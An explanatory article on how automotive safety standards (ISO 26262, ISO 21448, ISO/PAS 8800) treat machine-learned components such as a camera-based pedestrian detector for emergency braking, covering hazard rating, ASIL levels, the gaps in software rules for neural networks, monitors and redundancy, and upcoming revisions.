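# What automotive safety standards require of machine-learned components, their training data and AI-written safety documents

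## What do the automotive safety standards cover, and how are they applied?

Automotive safety standards set out how a manufacturer should find the dangers in a vehicle's electronic systems, reduce them, and show others that it has done enough. The central one is ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It first appeared in 2011 as the road-vehicle version of IEC 61508, a general industrial standard, and was last revised in 2018. It covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Newer documents cover systems that work as designed but not well enough to be safe, vehicles that drive themselves, and artificial intelligence.

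ISO 26262 was written for software that people specify and then code line by line. Cars now also contain learned components, which are software components whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from hand-written rules. Automotive engineers also use language models, which are neural networks that are trained on large amounts of text and generate text in reply to a prompt. The models' developers usually add preference tuning, which is further training towards answers that human or AI raters preferred.

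In some cars, a learned component called a pedestrian detector processes images from a camera behind the windscreen. When it finds a person in the car's path, the car brakes hard without waiting for the driver. Regulation No. 152 from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) covers this kind of advanced emergency braking in cars and vans, mainly for driving in towns. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for a machine-learned component in a pedestrian emergency braking system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A manufacturer could also ask a language model to draft the hazard analysis, requirements and safety case for its own detector, but the language model would not run in the car.

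### Items, hazards and hazardous events

Work under ISO 26262 begins with the item, the system or combination of systems that carries out a function of the vehicle. Here the item is the whole emergency braking function, from the camera through the detector and the control unit to the brakes. The item definition describes what the function does, where its boundaries lie and in what conditions it operates. Whatever falls outside the boundary is left out of the analysis. The boundary is getting harder to draw. In the talk *Developments in ISO 26262*, Ward (2024), head of functional safety at the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, pointed out that the concept of an item dates from when "commodity" systems such as braking and steering were separate, and asked what the item is in a car with a centralized architecture.

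A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by a malfunction of the item. The braking function has two obvious hazards, which are braking when it should not and failing to brake when it should. Engineers cannot rate either one by itself, because unwanted braking is much more dangerous in front of a lorry than in an empty car park. They therefore pair each hazard with a driving situation and rate the pair, which is called a hazardous event.

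According to the UN session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025), the French representative raised false activations of emergency braking in September 2025, after a fatal crash in Paris and media reports of false positives, and mentioned hundreds of reports to the French market surveillance authority. The representative of OICA, the international carmakers' association, replied that pressing the accelerator is one way to suppress unwanted braking, and noted that the car in the Paris crash was travelling at 140 km/h in a built-up area. Those reports do not separate faults from misjudgements by systems without a fault, and the choice of standard depends on that distinction.

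### Rating the risk

Hazard analysis and risk assessment, or HARA, is the step in which engineers list hazardous events and rate them. According to the public preview of Part 3 of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), they analyse the situations and identify hazards, then classify the hazardous events, determine safety goals and verify the result. Companies usually do this in workshops. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 anonymised cases from industrial projects, all about unintended drive force. Its data fields show roughly what a HARA row contains. They describe the situation (manoeuvre, road layout, weather, visibility, other traffic, whether a driver is present, speeds and distances) and record the engineers' conclusions, including who is at risk and how serious the risk is.

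Three ratings express that risk.

| Rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (S): how bad the harm could be | No injuries | Light or moderate injuries | Severe injuries, survival probable | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or death | – |
| Exposure (E): how often the vehicle is in the situation | Practically never | Very rarely | Under 1% of operating time | 1–10% of operating time | Over 10% of operating time |
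| Controllability (C): whether the people involved can avoid the harm | Controllable in general | At least 99% of drivers could | At least 90% could | Fewer than 90% could | – |

Exposure is the probability of being in a situation where a failure would matter, which newcomers often confuse with the probability that the component fails. In the HARA, analysts assume that the failure happens and disregard any safety mechanisms the designers intend to add, because the purpose of the analysis is to establish how good those mechanisms have to be. Controllability depends on how other road users can react, as well as the driver of the faulty car. For example, if that car stops suddenly on a motorway, the person who most needs to react is the driver behind.

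### The ASIL table

ISO 26262 assigns each combination of the three ratings a fixed Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which sets how rigorous development must be. ASIL D is the highest level and ASIL A the lowest. Below A is QM, for quality management, the rating for a hazardous event that needs no ISO 26262 safety measures beyond a manufacturer's normal quality work.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
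|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Adding the three ratings is a shortcut to the ASIL: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. If any rating is zero, the event gets no ASIL. Half of the table's 36 cells are QM and one is D.

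In the first hazard, on a motorway, a fault in the detector's hardware makes the system register a pedestrian who is not there, and the car brakes fully with traffic close behind. Severity is rated S3 because a following lorry could kill the occupants. Exposure is E4 because motorway driving in traffic makes up more than a tenth of many cars' operating time. Controllability is C3 because the following driver has perhaps a second to react, and many would fail. The ratings add up to 10, which makes the event ASIL D.

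The same fault gets a lower rating in a car park, at walking pace with another car behind. The worst likely result is a light injury (S1), parking takes up a modest share of operating time (E3), and nearly every driver behind could stop (C1). The sum is 5, which gives a rating of QM.

Another team could reasonably rate the motorway event lower. It might judge that traffic follows dangerously close for less than a tenth of operating time, which gives E3 and ASIL C. It might also rate controllability lower because the driver can override the braking with the accelerator, though that assumes a startled driver would think to do so. Each step on any of the three scales moves the result by one level. Wu and colleagues describe a case from their industrial data in which a car slows from 40 km/h at a junction while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The experts chose S3, E4 and C1,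 hence ASIL B, because the distance left room to react. With C3, two steps higher, the same event would have been ASIL D.

In Wu and colleagues' project, two functional-safety engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior colleague settled the rest. The two engineers had first calibrated on the rating rules together, and they were checking existing work rather than rating from scratch, so agreement on such ratings between unconnected companies is probably lower.

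Exposure can also give a failure that seems less serious a higher ASIL. In a dissertation on electromechanical brakes, Schrade found that the brake system must guarantee low decelerations at ASIL D, while high decelerations generally fall under lower levels. Low decelerations rate higher because drivers need gentle braking on every trip and very seldom need an emergency stop.

The second hazard, a fault that switches off pedestrian braking, can also be rated QM. The driver still has a working brake pedal and is no worse off than in a car without the function, so engineers can argue for C0. That argument assumes the driver is watching the road. In a driverless vehicle, the loss of pedestrian detection would be rated very differently, even if the component and the fault were identical.

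### Safety goals and the V model

For each hazardous event with an ASIL, engineers set a safety goal, which is a top-level requirement for the whole item. In this example, the goal might be that the function shall not brake fully when nothing is in the car's path. If several hazardous events share a goal, it takes the highest of their ASILs. Engineers also set a fault tolerant time interval for each goal, which is how long a fault can last before it could lead to harm.

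The functional safety concept then describes how the item will meet the goal. It might require the radar to confirm the camera's detection before full braking begins, or limit how long the detector alone can hold the brakes on. These requirements are then refined into hardware and software requirements, which inherit the ASIL. The ASIL determines which of the standard's methods apply and how strongly the standard recommends them. For example, one demanding measure checks whether software unit tests have exercised every logical condition in the code. ISO 26262 recommends this measure for ASIL A to C and highly recommends it for ASIL D.

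Engineers draw this sequence as a V. The left arm runs down from the concept through the system design to individual pieces of hardware and software, which are built at the bottom. The right arm runs up through testing and integration to the finished vehicle. Tests at each level on the right check the work at the same level on the left. Unit tests check the software design, system tests check the system requirements, and validation in the vehicle, at the top, checks whether the safety goals are met. ISO 26262 uses the V as its reference model for Parts 3 to 7, which run from the concept phase to production, operation and decommissioning.

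The hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) sits at the top of the left arm of the V-model, and the later steps depend on it. If it leaves out a hazardous event, no safety goal or requirement covers that event, and the tests on the right arm can all pass because they come from the requirements. A later analysis or a test driver may still catch the gap, but no step in the V itself would. Hazard analyses are among the documents that engineers are now trying to produce with language models.

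### Safety documents and independent reviewers

Nobody can tell from a finished car whether its makers considered the motorway case, so ISO 26262 requires written evidence at every stage. Each main clause of Part 3 lists the inputs to an activity, the requirements, and the documents that the activity must produce. These safety documents, which the standard calls work products, include the item definition, the HARA, the functional safety concept, requirements specifications, test reports and finally the safety case, which draws on all the others to argue that the item is safe.

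Compliance with ISO 26262 can turn into form-filling. Ward sees "tick box" mentalities in the industry, even though the standard mostly specifies what a company must do and leaves open how to do it. A hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) with every column filled in may still rest on poor judgement about controllability.

The main defence is review by people other than the authors. Part 2 of ISO 26262, on safety management, provides for reviews of key safety documents, audits of whether the company followed its own process, and an assessment of whether the item has achieved functional safety. It also sets grades of independence for the people who carry out these checks. The lowest grade requires only a different person. A stricter grade requires someone from another team who reports to a different superior, and the strictest requires someone from another department or organisation who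 is independent of the authors in management, resources and authority to release the product. Higher ASILs generally require more independence. These rules guard against the ordinary pressures on human colleagues, such as loyalty, deadlines and a shared boss. They predate the question of what independence means when a machine wrote the draft, or when the reviewer consults the same machine.

### Which document answers which question

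The scope statement of ISO 26262 limits the standard to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes the system's nominal performance, meaning how well it does its job when nothing is broken. Ward divides the causes of unsafe behaviour among three standards, with malfunctions under ISO 26262, unsafe effects of the intended behaviour under ISO 21448, and malicious attacks under ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard. The overview below adds the documents on automation and AI.

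| Document | Question it answers | Kind of document |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262:2018 | What if something in the system fails? | International standard |
| ISO 21448:2022 | What if nothing fails, but the system is not good enough for the situation? | International standard |
| UL 4600 | Does the safety case for an autonomous vehicle cover everything it should? | US standard from UL Standards & Engagement |
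| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | What must a manufacturer show about the AI elements in a vehicle? | Publicly available specification |
| ISO/TS 5083 | How should a manufacturer design, verify and validate an automated driving system as a whole? | Technical specification |

Several of these standards apply to the detector at once. ISO 26262 covers faults such as a burnt-out memory cell, while ISO 21448 covers cases where a camera system without faults misses a pedestrian in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 also applies because the detector's behaviour is learned. UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 become relevant if the manufacturer puts the detector into a self-driving vehicle.

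ISO's official page for ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes the document as covering AI elements in series-production vehicles, mainly machine learning. It addresses undesired vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient AI outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 each cover part of this range, and ISO/PAS 8800 replaces neither. The contents list of ISO's August 2024 draft includes a clause on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems and an annex on the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning. According to the official page, the document does not give specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. A language model that drafts the HARA is such a tool, and ISO 26262 has separate rules on confidence in tools.

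The document types in the last column differ in authority. An international standard has passed a vote of ISO's national member bodies. ISO issues a publicly available specification to meet an urgent need. It requires less agreement and has a limited life, after which ISO turns it into a more permanent document or withdraws it. ISO 21448 began as ISO/PAS 21448 in 2019 and became a full standard in 2022. ISO issues a technical specification when a subject is still developing and full agreement is not yet close. A technical report, such as ISO/TR 4804, the 2020 forerunner of ISO/TS 5083, gives information but contains no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot claim to conform to it. ISO already lists ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, and a third edition of ISO 26262 is in preparation.

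ISO sells these texts, at 227 Swiss francs for ISO/PAS 8800, so much public discussion of them relies on previews, drafts and secondary accounts.

### What is voluntary and what the law requires

ISO standards are voluntary, but carmakers write ISO 26262 into their contracts with suppliers, and a manufacturer that had ignored it would have to explain why in court after a crash. In Europe, Japan and many other markets, a public authority must approve a vehicle type before sale, a process called type approval. UNECE Regulation No. 157 sets approval requirements for automated lane keeping. The manufacturer must affirm that the system is free from unreasonable risks, support this with a hazard or risk analysis, identify the design methods and tools used for the software, and run a safety management system with periodic independent internal audits. The regulation accepts several well-known methods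 of analysis "or any similar process". The regulation mentions ISO 26262 in its rule on assessors, who must be competent in that standard and in ISO/PAS 21448. They spot-check selected hazards to establish that the manufacturer's argument is "understandable and logical" and that the system implements it. The European Union likewise requires makers of fully automated vehicles to document freedom from unreasonable safety risks and to have a safety management system.

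The UN rules for self-driving vehicles were still in transition in early December 2026. In June the UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, approved two parallel texts on automated driving systems. The first is a global technical regulation, formally established on 24 June by the votes of twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan and the United States, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The law firm Sidley (2026) explains that it does not bind manufacturers directly, because each party must carry it into domestic law. The second, UN Regulation No. 185, is meant for type approval. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said it was expected to enter into force in about a month, but the depositary notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July and gives the parties six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object,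 the regulation will take effect on adoption, around the end of January 2027. Both texts require audited safety management, proof that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitoring after sale. OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA described the texts as based on a safety case approach and established international standards, so safety cases will carry more legal weight once the rules apply. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a separate UN group on AI in vehicles plans to submit a reference document in June 2027.

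## Where does a learned component fit ISO 26262, and where does it not?

Part 6 of ISO 26262, on software development, assumes that engineers can say what software should do before they write it. Each document on the left arm of the V-model must describe the software in enough detail for reviewers to check the next document against it. The last of these, the component design, must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code from it. The safety case uses this chain of documents to connect a piece of code to the hazard it helps to prevent.

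Much of a pedestrian detector fits this scheme. The processor, the camera driver and the code that resizes images and carries out the network's arithmetic are conventional, and engineers can specify and test them in the usual way. The trained network is harder to fit because its behaviour depends on a very large number of weights, the numerical values that a training program adjusts.

### What specifies a pedestrian?

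The requirement "identify pedestrians" is clear enough to trace back to a hazard, but engineers cannot refine it into a full description of what the software should recognize as a pedestrian. A definition such as "an upright figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs" would leave out a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm and anyone half hidden by a parked van.

Spanfelner and colleagues (2012) pointed out that many advanced driving functions depend on perception and may have no complete specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), the founding study of machine learning under the standard, developed the point. It cites psychological research suggesting that rules only partly capture categories such as "pedestrian" and that examples are needed as well. Learning from examples may therefore be the only workable way to build a pedestrian detector,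 but it leaves engineers without the specification they are expected to check the result against under Part 6.

The training set is the collection of images that people have labelled as containing a pedestrian or not. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, explain why it cannot replace a specification. A specification can cover an unlimited number of inputs, including ones nobody has seen yet, while a training set covers only the images in it. Those images may not represent the road, and even a representative set contains few of the dangerous cases, because they are rare. The network may also learn incidental details of the images, and traffic may change after the engineers have collected them.

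Training does not count as verification either. It adjusts the weights so that the network reproduces the labels as well as it can, so agreement with the training set shows only that the training worked. A separate test set gives independent evidence, but only as a statistical estimate for images that resemble the test set. Conventional software tests also cannot cover every input, but testers can use the specification and readable code to reason about the inputs they did not try.

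### Five areas of conflict

Salay and colleagues examined the ten parts of the 2011 edition and found that learned components conflict with two of them, Part 3 on the concept phase and Part 6 on software. They grouped the conflicts into five areas and recommended a change to the standard for each.

| Area | What learning changes | Recommended change |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Drivers may stop paying attention because the system seems cleverer than it is, although nothing malfunctions | Widen the definition of a hazard |
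| Faults | Faults can lie in the training set, the network's layout or the learning algorithm | Require fault-finding tools designed for machine learning |
| Specification | An incomplete training set takes the place of a complete specification | Relax the demand for completeness where a function cannot be fully specified |
| Architecture | One network can replace a whole system of components | Allow learning only inside individual components |
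| Techniques | Many required techniques apply only to written code | State what a technique is for, not its details |

The conflict over faults is the mildest. A batch of mislabelled images is a new kind of fault, but it has a familiar effect, a wrong output for some input, so Salay and colleagues concluded that the existing failure analysis still applies. That conclusion overlooks a difference in how engineers treat errors. In the talk *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, O'Brien (2025), an assessor at the certification company exida, describes a consensus that engineers analyse hardware quantitatively and software qualitatively. ISO 26262 accordingly requires rigorous software development rather than a measured error rate. A learned component, however, always has an error rate, and designers must assume that it will sometimes fail.

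### How much of Part 6 still applies

Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in Part 6 and assessed whether the 34 that apply to individual software units work on a learned component. Some work unchanged, mostly because they do not depend on how the software works inside. Testers can still try extreme inputs or guess at likely errors. They can also inject faults by cutting connections in the network or changing weights at random. Other techniques need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues go through a program together. About 40% do not apply. For example, a rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a neural network.

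The average does not show that most of the highly recommended techniques that work unchanged on learned components carry that grade at the lower ASILs. This matters for the motorway case because an ASIL D detector would get the least help from the standard, even though it needs the most.

Salay and Czarnecki extended the count to 83 methods the following year. The increase of eight equals the number of coding guidelines on their list, so the earlier count probably left those out. They then separated two obstacles, the lack of a specification and the lack of interpretability, meaning that people cannot read a network and follow its reasoning. For each obstacle they calculated how much of the standard survives, using this formula for each ASIL *a*:

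S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

The sums run over all methods *m* of one type. C(m) is 1 if the method remains usable and 0 otherwise. R(m, a) is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method at ASIL *a*, 1 if it recommends it and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average over the four ASILs.

To see how the weighting works, suppose a standard listed only four verification methods and engineers wanted to use them on a network that nobody can interpret.

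| Invented list | Still usable? | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code inspection | No (0) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Static code analysis | No (0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Simulation | Yes (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Comparison with a reference system | Yes (1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At ASIL A the weights add up to 3 and the usable methods contribute 1, for a score of 0.33. ASIL B scores 1/4, or 0.25, and ASIL C and D each score 2/6, or 0.33. The average is 0.31. Half of the methods are usable, but the score is lower because the standard recommends the usable methods less strongly than the others.

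The real scores treat verification, which checks a design against the previous step, separately from testing, which runs the software.

| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Full specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The 0.97 assumes a full specification, which a pedestrian detector does not have. A detector built on a deep neural network is also uninterpretable, and Salay and Czarnecki did not score that combination. Their figures still imply upper limits of 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. The testing score would not fall much below 0.52, because an uninterpretable model rules out so few testing methods. By this measure, the detector keeps about half of the standard's testing and at most about a quarter of its verification.

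These scores are rough because two researchers judged which methods remain usable, the weights of 1 and 2 are a convention, and the formula leaves out how many faults each method finds. Both studies also analysed the 2011 edition, but ISO does not list machine learning among the main changes in the 2018 edition. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) notes that inspections and structural code coverage cannot be applied to a neural network in the way Part 6 describes. Coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run, and a typical network runs nearly all of its code on every image, so a single photograph can produce nearly full coverage.

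O'Brien lists more techniques that do not carry over directly, including tracing requirements to the implementation, static code analysis, and unit testing, which Salay and Czarnecki count as largely usable. They seem to disagree because Salay and Czarnecki treat the whole network as one unit that testers can run, while O'Brien looks for building blocks inside it.

Giving a learned component a higher ASIL achieves little if the methods that level calls for do not work on the component. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of research and regulation, supports calls for a new kind of integrity level for AI.

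### Stating the purpose of a technique

Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard could require the purpose of a technique instead of the technique itself. For example, the rule about variable names exists to make code easier to understand, so the standard could instead require accepted techniques that increase clarity. This works where an accepted equivalent exists. For a large neural network, engineers have no agreed equivalent of reading the code line by line, so a purpose-based rule would leave each company and its assessor to decide what is good enough. The same problem has already appeared with ISO/PAS 8800. O'Brien welcomes the freedom it gives companies but reports that they have not yet agreed how to show that they have met its requirements.

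### Partial specifications

Engineers who cannot completely define a pedestrian can still write down some conditions that must hold. Salay and Czarnecki describe several kinds of condition and propose requiring the strongest partial specification available, together with requirements for the data.

A necessary condition, such as being less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall, holds for every pedestrian. A sufficient condition, such as being a standing figure with a connected head, torso, arms and legs, guarantees that something is a pedestrian. An invariant is a change that should not affect the detector's output, such as moving the person to another part of the image. Formally, F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I, where F is the detector and g is the change. Engineers can use such conditions to check the training data, guide the training, test the finished network or monitor its output on the road.

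In the braking example, necessary conditions mainly reduce false alarms. A height limit would stop the car from braking for a giant figure on a billboard, but not for a life-size one at a bus stop. It could also reject a child sitting on a tall parent's shoulders. Salay and Czarnecki claim only that the limit is highly likely to hold.

A sufficient condition for being a pedestrian would help against missed pedestrians, but software can check it only if it can already recognise features such as arms and legs, which are as hard to define as pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. Invariants avoid part of this problem. Testers can take an image known to contain a pedestrian, shift or darken it, and check whether the detector still finds the person, but they still have to decide how dark the image can get before a miss is acceptable.

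More recent work uses numerical targets in place of the missing description. Hawkins (2025) works through the example of a stop-sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. When a stop sign on the vehicle's path is within 80 metres, the network must detect it in 95% of frames and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. Engineers derive these figures from the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, the camera's frame rate and the braking distance.

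Such a requirement is testable and traces back to a hazard, but what counts as a stop sign is defined only by the labels. Successive frames also look alike, so a branch that hides the sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next. The network is therefore likely to miss a sign three times in a row more often than once in 8,000 attempts (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05), which would be the rate if errors in successive frames were independent.

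Deriving a numerical target for the AI component can be the hardest part. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) says that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into such targets. It argues that they have not done so for Level 3 systems, which drive by themselves until they ask the driver to take over.

### Redundancy and monitors

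Salay and colleagues doubt that more or better training data could ever lower the error rate enough for high ASILs. They recommend designs that tolerate errors, such as using two pedestrian detectors with different models and training sets, and treating disagreement between them as a sign of a possible mistake.

ISO 26262 allows for redundancy through ASIL decomposition, in which engineers assign redundant safety requirements to separate elements. This can lower the ASIL that each element has to meet. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), the standard's vocabulary, makes sufficient independence between the elements a condition. Two networks can have different architectures and still share a weakness. If both were trained on few images of wheelchair users, both may miss the same person, and comparing their outputs would not reveal the error. Using different kinds of sensors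 makes a stronger case for independence, though heavy rain can degrade more than one of them.

Another arrangement puts a simple conventional monitor over the learned component. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, describe such a "safety cage" for a network that estimates how much charge remains in a car battery. The monitor watches voltage and temperature and can block the estimate before the battery dangerously overheats. Engineers can then assign the strict safety requirements to the monitor, which they can develop with conventional methods. Skoglund and colleagues warn that this works fully only if the monitor can intervene in every type of network failure. In their example it cannot, so some safety requirements still apply to the network, such as those for an estimate that sticks at a plausible value.

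The same limit affects the two braking hazards differently. To prevent braking for a pedestrian who is not there, a monitor can check whether the radar detects any object ahead. To catch a missed pedestrian, it would have to classify the object as a person, or at least as something worth braking for, and the engineers gave that task to the network because they could not program it.

### Keeping learning inside components

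Salay and Czarnecki would have engineers decide at the start of each project which safety requirements they can fully specify. Engineers must program those and may use learning only for the rest. With suitable sensors, they can program "detect obstacles within 10 metres", but not "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres". Sometimes a project can replace the second requirement with the first, because pedestrians are obstacles too. In emergency braking, this replacement raises the risk of unwanted braking, an ASIL D hazard, because the car brakes hard for every obstacle, including a drifting plastic bag.

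Confining learning to components keeps the surrounding architecture conventional, but end-to-end driving removes that architecture. In 2016 Bojarski and colleagues trained a single network to produce steering commands from raw sensor data, without separate components for finding the lane or planning a path. ISO defines an architecture as a representation that identifies the building blocks and their boundaries, and allocates requirements to them. An end-to-end network has layers, but none of them is allocated a requirement such as detecting pedestrians.

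Researchers may find a region of the network that responds to pedestrians, but Salay and colleagues point out that retraining on slightly different data can change this internal structure arbitrarily. A safety analysis based on it might no longer hold after the next software update. In the braking example, the network would issue a braking command without first reporting a detection, so the radar could no longer confirm what the camera detected.

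A manufacturer could treat the entire network as one component and test it as a closed box. Part 6 discourages this by requiring limits on component size. The V-model would also run straight from a vehicle-level requirement to the weights, with nothing in between to check. Salay and colleagues therefore recommended that ISO 26262 allow learning only at component level. This is the clearest of their proposed changes, but it excludes end-to-end systems rather than showing how to assess them. An independent monitor can still limit what such a network does, but only for hazards that the monitor can recognise by itself.

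### Are trained weights calibration data?

One reading of ISO 26262 treats a neural network's weights as calibration data, which would make the problem look much smaller. The code that runs the network is ordinary and fairly short, and the weights are numbers that it loads. ISO defines calibration data as values applied as software parameters after the software build, such as an engine's idle speed and its characteristic diagrams. ISO adds in a note that calibration data contains no executable or interpretable code. Engineers would then develop the code under Part 6 and handle the weights under that part's rules for calibration data.

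The wording fits a set of weights quite well, since weights and engine diagrams are both tables of numbers that shape behaviour. Some model files also describe the network's structure, which other software reads and carries out, and this is closer to interpretable code. A manufacturer could avoid the difficulty by storing the weights separately from that description.

Treating the weights as calibration fails because they determine which function the network performs. The same network code can detect pedestrians or read speed limits depending on the weights loaded into it. An engineer can say what an idle speed should be and what range is safe, but cannot do so for a single weight. Salay and colleagues describe the layers as a generic execution layer and regard the training as what implements the function. If assessors accepted the weights as calibration, the code could pass every unit test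 before anyone had examined how the detector behaves.

Other interpretations keep the two together. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) treats the frozen trained model as the product of software unit implementation, the step where a programmer would otherwise write code, and adds dataset development to the V-model. According to Skoglund and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 also counts the weights as part of the AI model. This reading is safer because it requires engineers to verify the learned behaviour.

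### What ISO/PAS 8800 tailors

The gap analysis of ISO 26262 in Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800 is mostly about the software rules. In ISO's August 2024 draft, the annex has about one page on tailoring Part 4, which covers the system level, and about six on tailoring Part 6, which covers software. Annex F covers how to identify software units in systems based on neural networks, the question on which O'Brien and the two Salay studies disagree. Both annexes are informative, so they offer guidance but set no requirements.

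Skoglund and colleagues explain that ISO 26262 still covers the vehicle function as a whole, its conventional parts and any conventional component inside the AI system, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a unit and the trained model. In the pedestrian detector, the step that resizes the image therefore falls under ISO 26262 and the network under ISO/PAS 8800. Hawkins notes that hardware faults and ordinary programming errors also stay under ISO 26262.

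In place of the lost techniques, ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on less detailed principles for building a safety argument for each project. Its introduction, in ISO's preview of the published text, says that AI applications vary too widely and change too fast for detailed requirements on process or product. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026) analysed twelve interviews with industry professionals and researchers. Some of the practitioners knew ISO/PAS 8800, but formal company frameworks for following it were largely absent.

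### The third edition of ISO 26262

The 2018 edition of the software rules, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6*, remains current. ISO confirmed it on 6 November 2024, its catalogue entry shows. Work on a replacement had begun about two weeks earlier, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of DIN, the German standards body.

UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) describes early plans for the new edition, which would tailor Part 6 to machine learning, add guidelines for handling training data and align the standard with ISO/PAS 8800. It would also extend Part 6's Annex C, on software configuration, to cover the configuration of machine learning, which could settle how the standard classifies trained weights.

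UL's estimate of publication in 2027 is out of date. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update*, a consultancy's summary from mid-2026, gives a second draft in late 2026, a draft for formal vote in late 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. Part 6 had attracted about 300 comments, more than any other part, and Omnex still lists the validation of machine learning among the gaps for the committees to close. Official records also point to 2028 at the earliest. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* was still a working draft when its comment period closed on 3 March 2026, and it still had to go through the committee and voting stages.

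Detailed rules for learned components may end up in another standard. On the same day in March, ISO registered a proposal for *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, which would set general requirements for AI and leave machine learning to later parts of the series. The working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* still excludes nominal performance from its scope. If the rest of the third edition keeps that limit, ISO 21448 will continue to cover cases where a detector misses a pedestrian even though nothing has broken.

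## How do the standards treat a component that is wrong without being broken?

ISO 21448 addresses the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These are weaknesses in specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing has broken. The standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), applies to functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to understand the traffic situation, especially emergency intervention systems, so it covers the pedestrian detector.

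An engineer could instead treat blindness in low sun as a design fault and handle it under ISO 26262. ISO (2022) acknowledges this reading but keeps the two standards separate, because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers only departures from it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how BMW developed its first Level 3 system, objects that the separation creates extra work, because engineers have to keep two sets of activities and documents consistent. It adds that overlaps between standards can leave it unclear who is responsible for a problem.

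### How low sun leads to a collision

ISO 21448 describes a chain of cause and effect that runs from a condition on the road to an injury.

| Step | Meaning | The detector in low sun |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A condition in a driving scenario that activates a weakness | The sun is just above the horizon, behind a person crossing the road |
| Functional insufficiency | The weakness itself | The training set had few such images, and glare hides the person's outline |
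| Output insufficiency | An inadequate output from one element of the system | The detector reports no pedestrian for a second or more |
| Hazardous behaviour | What the vehicle does as a result | The car does not brake |
| Harm | Injury, if nobody brings the situation under control | The driver brakes too late |

The weakness can lie in the specification, the performance or both. If the requirement specifies only "daylight", testers have no reason to try a sun five degrees above the horizon. If the camera still performs poorly in low sun when the requirement includes it, the performance is insufficient and rewriting the requirement will not help.

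ISO also distinguishes weaknesses that are dangerous alone from those that are dangerous only in combination with a weakness elsewhere. If the radar could start the braking by itself, a miss by the camera would matter only when the radar also missed. But if the radar has to confirm the camera's detection before full braking, a miss by either sensor prevents full braking. Requiring confirmation therefore makes unnecessary full braking less likely, but makes it more likely that the car won't brake fully when it needs to.

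### Why a QM rating does not settle the matter

Engineers rate the severity and controllability of these events on scales like those in ISO 26262. If both ratings are above zero, they must assess the remaining risk, however rarely the situation occurs. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to a hands-off driving function that may mistake a road beside a motorway for the motorway and offer to take over the steering. They rate the event S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 still requires further work because severity and controllability are both above zero.

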